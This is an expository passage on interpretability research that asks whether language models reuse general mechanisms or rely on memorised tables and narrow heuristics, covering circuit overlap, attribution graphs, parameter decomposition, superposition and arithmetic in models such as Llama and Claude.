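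### What overlap counts leave out

The measured overlap between circuits depends heavily on the size of the parts researchers count. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) found that the blocks of neurons between attention layers made up most of the overlap, because every circuit included all of them. Excluding the parts all the circuits shared cut each circuit to half its size or less. One such block in GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 neurons, so two tasks could easily use the same block for different purposes.

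In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks than circuits of heads and blocks. This might mean that the larger components hold separate mechanisms. But few neurons recurred even across examples of the same task, so neurons may be too small a unit to reveal a shared operation, especially if the model spreads it over many of them.

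Looking at what shared heads attend to helps somewhat. The same work examined three such heads in Llama-3.2-3B. One sent 7.9 times more attention to the start of the text than to the prompt. Heads like this often just absorb spare attention, so finding one in several circuits reveals little about how the model solves the tasks. The other two attended to the relevant words whatever the task, which is more suggestive of a general operation.

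The most important heads may be the least widely shared. *K-MSHC* (2025) found that tasks in Gemma-9B shared very few of their strongest heads and more of their weaker ones. An overlap percentage that counts all heads equally would not show this difference.

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) counted shared heads and compared their outputs. On average, 73% of the heads that represented a task were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples, and they produced the same outputs in both cases. A head shared by different tasks often produced different outputs for each. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) adds that a head's effect on later components may also change with the task. The head could still be performing the same operation each time, as an adder does when it gives different outputs for different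 numbers, but researchers have to test for this instead of assuming it.

*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It studies contextual entrainment, in which something earlier in a prompt influences a later answer. Searches based on different relations selected different sets of heads, as if each relation had its own circuit. But intervening on part of each set also worked for other families of relations. If the model had used a separate circuit for each relation, the interventions would have transferred poorly. Comparing only the lists of heads would have missed this shared part.

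### Adding 6 and 9 in an academic citation

Attribution graphs trace circuits through latents, which are smaller units than heads. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built them for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents. Their method keeps the original model's attention patterns and adds an error term for whatever the transcoder misses. Each graph covers one prompt and shows how much each active latent contributes to later latents and to the output. The researchers then remove weak connections and group latents with similar meanings.

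The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, which the researchers test by suppressing or swapping latents in that model. For example, the graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas" leads from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When they replaced the latents for Texas with those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". This passes a transplant test, since the later layers produced the capital of whichever state they received. The transplanted signal sometimes had to be stronger when it represented something other than a US state, so the mechanism may not work the same way for all places.

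For 36 + 59, the graph had two main paths. One estimated that the answer was close to 92. The other used a latent for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, written "_6 + _9", which led to latents for numbers ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The "_6 + _9" latent was also active in text that didn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped predict the minute a measurement would end, and in academic citations, the year of publication. One citation was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the latent with one for "_9 + _9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the last digit came from 9 + 9 = 18.

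That is good evidence of reuse, because the model apparently used the same step for explicit sums and for publication years. The swap also changed the answer in a specific way, which is harder to explain by general damage than an arbitrary wrong answer would be. But the reused step is an entry in a small lookup table. There are only 100 pairs of final digits, or 55 if the order doesn't matter, and the model appears to map each pair to the final digit of its sum. Among the 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, the "_6 + _9" entry applies to 200, counting either order. The model saves space by using one table in many contexts, even though the table itself is memorised.

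Claude can also use a result without outputting it. It answered "(4 + 5) * 3" with 27. The latents for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards answering "9", but they also activated latents that used the 9 in the multiplication. Other latents, which responded to the type of expression, helped determine which effect prevailed. The same latents can therefore provide either a final answer or an intermediate one, much as a program can print a function's result or pass it to another function.

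The swap in the citation is evidence of reuse, but the lookup table may be an artifact of the transcoder, since transcoders can break one geometric operation into separate sums. Lindsey and colleagues report that they got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition divides the weights themselves. It represents each weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, such as

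*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where Δ is a small remainder. Training looks for pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input. A head with two overlapping operations should yield two pieces, one needed for names and the other for colours. A head with one shared operation should yield a single piece that both tasks need.

Requiring the pieces to add up to *W* makes it harder to mistake a shared operation for two separate ones. Suppose *W* = *uv*ᵀ and the decomposition has one copy of *W* for names and another for colours. The copies add up to 2*uv*ᵀ, which is too large. Halving each copy corrects the sum, but then each task needs both halves, so neither piece is specific to one task. A transcoder doesn't have this constraint, because its latents only have to reproduce the right output.

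*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first of these methods in 2025, and it recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including some in superposition. Each of its pieces was as large as the whole network, so it needed too much compute for language models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) needed less because its pieces were matrices of the form *uv*ᵀ, each confined to one layer. But a mechanism may need several of these matrices, and the paper didn't solve how to group them when the right groups aren't already known.

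Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a full language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. A small auxiliary network assigns each piece an importance *g* between 0 and 1 at every token. The researchers can then multiply that piece by any number from *g* to 1. If its importance is 0, it should make no difference whether the piece is off, on or anywhere in between. They train the decomposition against random settings and against adversarial ones, which a search picks to do as much damage as possible.

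This is stricter than switching off all the unimportant pieces together. Two pieces might cancel each other, so that removing both is harmless but removing only one changes the answer. A method that only removed them together would wrongly dismiss both. The Alignment Forum post on *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that adversarial testing seemed important for finding the pieces that matter in a circuit, and suggests that this casts some doubt on circuits found by other methods.

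The decomposition had room for 38,912 pieces but used only about 10,000, of which about 205 were important at a typical token. It used about as many when given anywhere from half to four times as much room, whereas transcoders kept adding latents as their dictionaries grew. The number of pieces used therefore seems to depend less on the size researchers choose than a transcoder's number of latents does.

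The count also gives a rough idea of how tightly the model packs its mechanisms. The decomposition covers 24 matrices, each with at most 768 independent directions, or 18,432 in all. It found about 10,000 pieces, well below that limit, and one attention layer's query matrix had only 15 in use. We would expect more if the weights held as many small circuits as the theoretical constructions allow. The model could still use superposition, because some matrices may have more pieces than dimensions even if the average is lower, the pieces' directions can overlap, and the method may have combined mechanisms that should be separate.

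Several pieces look like parts of shared subroutines. In one attention layer, a query piece and a key piece together favour recent tokens. The query piece is important on 96.7% of tokens and the key piece on 99.8%, and both act across several heads. None of that layer's query and key pieces was confined to one head. An operation can therefore extend over several heads and share them with other operations, which makes the overlap between lists of heads even harder to interpret.

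### When one piece holds two mechanisms

The original ambiguity can return even after the weights have been split. Suppose two unrelated circuits read from different directions but write to the same one. Their matrices combine exactly into a single piece:

*uv*₁ᵀ + *uv*₂ᵀ = *u*(*v*₁ + *v*₂)ᵀ

A piece that takes part in two unrelated computations looks like a shared operation, because both tasks need it. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a piece seemed to take part in one computation when its input was strongly positive and in an unrelated one when its input was strongly negative. This resembles the antipodal pairs in Elhage and colleagues' toy model.

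To discourage such combinations, the researchers added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a piece is important. A piece with full importance on 200 tokens contributes 200 × log₂ 201, or about 1,530. Two pieces with full importance on 100 tokens each contribute about 1,332 in total, so separating two circuits that operate on different tokens lowers the penalty. Separating circuits that always operate on the same tokens does not. According to a comment on the LessWrong post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the method would struggle with circuits in the same layer that are active on every token, or always active together. Very general operations are among the most likely to be active everywhere, so the method may have the most trouble with the mechanisms that matter most here.

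The decomposition also leaves out part of the model's behaviour. With only the important pieces switched on, it predicted text about as well as the original model had after 12% of its training. The adversarial search can still find damaging combinations. After 20 steps, the decomposition's predictions diverged from the original model's by 0.83, and after 320 steps by 40. Pieces marked as unimportant evidently matter in some combinations, although Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness wouldn't necessarily be desirable.

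Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, developed ASPD, a version for larger models. It learns activation features and pieces of a weight matrix together, so that each feature determines when a corresponding piece is active. It trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's immediate output, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues relied on the model's final predictions.

In the test used to compare the methods, a language model saw four examples on which one piece was active and one example from another piece, and had to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20.

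| Model | ASPD | Bushnaq and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.22 |

On Qwen-3-8B, removing selected ASPD pieces also affected the intended feature much more specifically than removing random ones, while the other method did no better than random. Cao and colleagues ran these tests of a competing method themselves, and the tests cover only one matrix in each model.

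ASPD also lacks two requirements that help make parameter decomposition useful for detecting shared operations. Its pieces don't have to add up to the original weights, and unimportant pieces don't have to be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues left out these requirements because they had mixed or negative effects on the results. They also note that a transcoder is a special case of their approach. Transcoders can split one shared operation into several narrower pieces, and without the two requirements, it isn't clear what would stop ASPD from doing the same.

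In a separate analysis, they applied ASPD to all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 Small and examined the same name task that Merullo and colleagues had studied. In one inhibition head, a query piece and a key piece contributed strongly to the head's attention to the repeated name. Removing this pair from the weights largely suppressed that attention, which is causal evidence that the pair matters. This edit is much more selective than removing the whole head.

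To test for reuse, researchers would have to make the same edit while the model performs other tasks that depend on the head. If the pair holds a shared operation, the model should do worse on those tasks too. If the model still performs them normally after the edit but fails when the whole head is removed, the head probably holds separate operations.

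## Does denser storage show that a model has learned general algorithms?

Tracing mechanisms takes a lot of work and covers only a few of them at a time. One could instead argue from capacity that a language model that compresses well must have learned general algorithms. On this argument, models have to compress their training text because there is far more of it than they can store, and the best way to compress data is to find the process that produced it.

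Models do run short of space, but they can cope without learning a general algorithm. A table of the million sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 999 would take about 10.7 million bits, since each answer carries about 10.7 bits on average when sums near 999 are the most common. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a million parameters can store only about 2 million bits.

The model could store the 187,000 most common sums and get the rest wrong. If some sums appear much more often than others in its training text, these errors may add little to its training loss.

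The model could also store only statistics. A table with one entry for each of the 100 pairs of hundreds digits gives the approximate size of the answer. This reduces the model's uncertainty from 10.7 bits to 7.4 on every sum, saving 3.3 million bits in total, but its best guess is still right only 1% of the time.

A model could also pack its table of memorized facts more densely. Allen-Zhu and Li's models did this when training repeated each fact more often, even though the facts were random and there was no algorithm to learn.

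Finally, the model could combine many narrow rules, such as "two even numbers have an even sum". Each rule applies to many sums but isn't a general method for adding numbers.

### Memorised examples in superposition

Superposition can hold memorised examples as well as general features, so its presence doesn't show which of the two a model has stored. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, using Elhage and colleagues' toy model. They gave it two dimensions and 10,000 features, each absent from 99.9% of inputs. They trained it repeatedly on a fixed set of examples, each rescaled to length one, whereas the original experiments had used an unlimited supply of new inputs.

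When the training set was small, the feature directions were scattered irregularly, but the activations for the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. The network represented each whole example as a single feature.

Suppose there are 30 examples with no features in common. The corners are 12 degrees apart, so neighbouring directions overlap by 0.98. The network can still separate them by making the directions about 6.8 times as long and subtracting 44.8 from each reading. The reading is then 1 for the right example, 0 for its neighbours and negative for the rest, which the ReLU sets to 0. Memorised examples are ideal for superposition because only one training example is present at a time, so they never collide. Henighan and colleagues note that with unlimited numerical precision, the network could memorise any number of such examples.

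With large training sets, the network switched to general features. It generalised by arranging five of them in a pentagon and largely ignoring the other 9,995. Each feature is active on one input in a thousand, so about 99.5% of inputs contain none of the five. With training sets of intermediate size, the network neither memorised nor generalised well, and its error on new inputs rose before it fell. Morris and colleagues saw the same double descent in language models.

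Two outside researchers, Adam Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn, reproduced the main findings in comments published with the paper, although Jermyn's networks switched at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. Jermyn also found that stronger weight decay had no visible effect on when networks switched. It should have made them switch earlier if the trigger were weight decay penalising long directions and so stopping the network from storing more examples. When he varied the sparsity, networks switched once each feature had appeared about ten times. This suggests that the switch depends on having enough data to tell the features apart, whether or not the network has run out of storage space. The pattern was less clear with more dimensions, and Jermyn thinks the amount of data may not be the full explanation.

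He also repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000. The network represented that example with its own direction, alongside four general features, and dropped the fifth feature. A single layer can therefore hold both memorised examples and general features in overlapping directions, and counting the directions would not distinguish them.

### Overloaded memories

A similar switch happens in Hopfield networks, an older kind of network that stores patterns in the connections between on-off neurons. A fixed formula sets each connection's weight by adding up the products of the two neurons' values across all the patterns. Given a damaged pattern, the network updates its neurons one by one until it settles, ideally on the original. A network with *N* neurons can store about 0.138*N* unrelated patterns, so 32,000 neurons can store about 4,400.

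In *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples* (2024), Kalaj, Lauditi and colleagues stored patterns that each combined several hidden features. With few patterns, the network kept them all. With more patterns, it lost them but became stable on the individual features, which the researchers had not stored separately. With even more patterns, it became stable on the original patterns again and also on new combinations of the same features.

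Overloading helped here because the patterns shared features. When a network stores too many unrelated patterns, there are no shared features to find, and the patterns are lost. Whether a shortage of room leads to generalisation therefore also depends on the data.

*Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) applies the same idea to diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step. On this account, separate memories merge into a continuous range of outputs once the data exceed a critical capacity. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) reports that models with fewer parameters switch from memorising to generalising at smaller training sets. That is better evidence for capacity pressure than the toy model provides. But an image generator generalises by producing plausible new images, which is a much weaker achievement than correctly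 solving a whole class of problems.

### Lower loss from less interference

Larger language models predict text better, and this too might seem to show that they learn better algorithms. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, show that less interference could produce much of the same improvement. They used a version of the toy model with features of unequal frequency. Interference between two features is typically around 1/√*m* in a layer of width *m*, and the loss counts its square, so

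loss ∝ (1/√*m*)² = 1/*m*

Doubling the network's width halves its loss. The network's only task is to reproduce its input, so the wider version has learned no new procedure; it reproduces the same features with less error.

This holds under strong superposition, in which the network represents every feature. When Liu and colleagues weakened superposition by increasing weight decay, the network kept the most common features and dropped the rest. Its loss was close to 4/3 of the combined frequency of the dropped features. If the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^*α*, with *α* above 1, the loss falls only as 1/*m*^(*α*−1), where *m* is the network's width. For tokens in real text, *α* is close to 1, so such a model would improve very slowly with width. Under strong superposition, the loss fell as about 1/*m* for a wide range of frequency distributions.

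They then fitted the losses of four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, to the formula

*L* = *C*/*m*^*a* + constant

where the constant covers whatever doesn't depend on model size. The exponent *a* came out at 0.91 ± 0.04. At that rate, doubling the width cuts the part of the loss that depends on size to 53%, compared with 50% for an exact 1/*m*.

The close match doesn't establish the cause. Liu and colleagues treated tokens as the features and measured overlaps only in the output head, the final matrix that turns activations into a score for each token. Squared overlaps fell roughly as 1/*m*, as they would for random directions. Shi and colleagues point out that measurements of the head don't identify what drives the loss across the whole network. The wider models were also deeper, and Liu and colleagues don't know how much of the loss comes from processing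 in the layers. They suggest that this part might shrink at a similar rate.

Even so, the toy model shows that loss can fall smoothly as the network gets larger while the network learns no new algorithm. A smooth fall in a language model's loss is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned one.

### A million sums in a million parameters

A sounder version of the capacity argument starts from what a model can answer. Suppose the million-parameter model gets all million sums right. A flat table would need 10.7 million bits, over five times what the model can hold at 2 bits per parameter and about three times what it can hold at 3.6. Superposition can't close the gap, because it doesn't shrink the table. The model also can't have dropped the rare sums or kept only statistics, because it would then get many answers wrong. So it must be using some regularity in how addition works.

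This argument is strong and requires no access to the model's internals, but it rules out only the flat table. The school method also uses a table, with one entry for each combination of two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, or 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries. Each entry is a total from 0 to 19, so the table takes about 860 bits. For 347 + 285, the model would look up 7 + 5 = 12, then 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, then 3 + 2 + 1 = 6, and get 632.

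The entries in this table are memorised. A table of 200 arbitrary totals would take up as much space. The generality comes entirely from reusing the table at each digit, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku reuses a small table of final digits across different kinds of text.

Many other mechanisms would also fit within 2 million bits. A model could have a separate copy of the small table for each digit, at about 2,600 bits in all. It would get every three-digit sum right but have no table for a fourth digit. It could memorise all 10,000 sums of two-digit numbers and use a small table for the hundreds, which takes about 75,000 bits. Or it could use the full 2 million bits for a large collection of narrow rules. The calculation limits how large the mechanism can be but doesn't identify which one the model uses.

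### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

Real language models seem to use something between a flat table and the school method. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Each operand and answer was small enough to fit in a single token.

They found that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where neurons in the middle and later layers produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or roughly 1.5%, were enough for each operation. Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the numbers. One was active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it made the model more likely to answer with a number in that range. Others responded to even numbers, particular digits or remainders.

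Such rules can pick out an exact answer when they overlap. The range from 150 to 180 leaves 31 candidates. A rule for answers ending in 8 would reduce these to 158, 168 and 178, and a rule for answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 would leave only 158, the right answer. The range rule comes from a real neuron, and the other two are illustrations. The range rule applies to about 26,000 subtractions of numbers below 1,000, so a collection of such rules can be far smaller than a table of answers.

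Nikankin and colleagues call the result a "bag of heuristics". Their automatic procedure matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the questions that rule covered fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and by less on other questions. Accuracy stayed above zero partly because each answer depends on several rules. Switching off neurons for several rules that applied to a question lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply.

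The model's mistakes also look more like those of a collection of rules than of an algorithm. On average, more rules applied to the questions it got wrong than to those it got right, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support. In Pythia-6.9B, which has public copies from throughout training, the rules developed gradually. They already accounted for most of the model's arithmetic in the earliest copy that could do it well, and there was no sign of a different method at any stage.

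A shortage of space doesn't explain why Llama uses rules either. The 3,200 neurons that matter most for addition have roughly 39 million weights, judging by the model's dimensions. At 2 bits per weight, they could store a flat table of all the sums below 1,000 more than ten times over. These neurons are probably used for other things too, but a model this large could have fit the table.

### Are the rules pieces of an algorithm?

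Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Modular Arithmetic* that arithmetic in these models is better organised than a bag of heuristics. They looked for neurons whose activity depended on the digits in one position and found largely separate groups for units, tens and hundreds. They then ran the model on 347 + 231, which is 578, but replaced the activity of the units group with its activity from 261 + 512, which is 773. Only the last digit of the answer changed, giving 573.

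On this view, some heuristics are parts of digit-by-digit addition. A neuron that activates for answers from 900 to 999 in effect detects a hundreds digit of 9, and one that activates for even answers responds to the units digit. In a small sample, Baeumel and colleagues found that a neuron's rule usually matched its digit group.

The swaps didn't always work. In Llama 3 8B, they produced exactly the intended sum 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. In Llama 3 70B, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%. The main tests also left out every sum with a carry, the one step that connects the digits. When the researchers swapped in units activity from a sum with a carry, the units digit tended to change, but the tens digit didn't go up by one. They conclude that the model probably handles carrying elsewhere, but they didn't find where.

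Separate neurons for each digit suggest that the model stores several copies of a small table rather than using one table three times. This makes sense for a model that writes the whole answer as one token, because it can't send the result for one digit back through the same layers. Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time, so it could use the same neurons on each pass. Baeumel and colleagues tested only its hundreds digit, so their results don't show whether it does.

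Narrow rules can be shared subroutines. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code. The same set of neurons was important in all three formats, and removing it did far more damage than removing an equal number of random neurons. The researchers then took calculations that the model got right as code or as a word problem but wrong in symbols. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of multiplications. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

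This is good evidence that the last stages of the calculation are shared. It is weaker evidence that the whole calculation is shared, because the copied activity came from layers where the answer was already forming. That activity may have contained a nearly finished answer. Also, on average only 31% of the neurons had exactly the same set of rule types in all three formats, though the sets overlapped heavily.

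Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) also found narrow mechanisms in arithmetic, using a different approach. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, they split weight matrices into components and ranked each component by how sharply the average loss over ordinary text would rise if it changed. Components that matter to many inputs rank high, while a component used to recite one passage ranks low because it hardly affects the average, even if it matters a great deal to that passage.

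Removing the low-ranking components from a 7-billion-parameter model suppressed much of its word-for-word recitation. The model also got worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but it could still find facts in a supplied text and do general logical reasoning. The researchers suggest that arithmetic depends on specialised directions in the weights, whether or not the model has memorised the sums. This is consistent with either a bag of heuristics or a general algorithm for addition. Most text contains no sums, so even a general algorithm would matter to few inputs and might rank low for that reason alone.

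### Three tests on one model

Capacity calculations, held-out questions and causal tests can each mislead when used alone. A model can be too small to store every answer in a flat table and still use narrow rules. It can get a few held-out sums right by interpolating, as Barron and White's smallest model may have done. A causal test can show that two tasks share a mechanism without showing that the mechanism works on new inputs. The tests are much more informative together, because different mechanisms would produce different combinations of results.

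Suppose a researcher trains models of many sizes from scratch on addition, leaving out every sum with 7 and 8 in the tens place but keeping sums with 7 and 8 in the units place. The researcher then disables whatever adds 7 and 8 in the units place and checks how this affects addition in the tens place.

| Mechanism | Storage as numbers grow from three to four digits | 7 + 8 in the tens | Tens after disabling 7 + 8 in the units |
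|---|---|---|---|
| Flat table | 10.7 million to 1.4 billion bits | Fails | No such part to disable |
| Narrow rules | Depends on the rules | Works for some sums | Small effects on many sums |
| A table for each digit | 2,600 to 3,400 bits | Fails | Unaffected |
| One reused table | 860 bits for both | Succeeds | 7 + 8 fails there too |

To measure the growth in storage, the researcher would find the smallest model that answers almost every sum, first for three digits and then for four. Success in a model too small for the flat table would be informative, but failure would be hard to interpret, because training may not find a mechanism that would fit. The researcher must also hold out a whole class of digits, because if only random sums were left out, a separate table for each digit would do as well as one reused table.

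Researchers can't remove a class of sums from the training text of an existing language model, but they can change how they present the sums. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites work in which models that were good at ordinary addition did badly with unfamiliar symbols, or gave different answers to A + B and B + A. Trouble with unfamiliar symbols might mean that the model has no general adder, or that it has one that the symbols don't activate. To help decide between these, a researcher could run the model on the same sum in ordinary digits, copy its representations of the two numbers from a layer before the answer starts to form, and insert them into the run with unfamiliar symbols. If the model then added the numbers correctly, it had an adder but had failed to convert the symbols into numbers.
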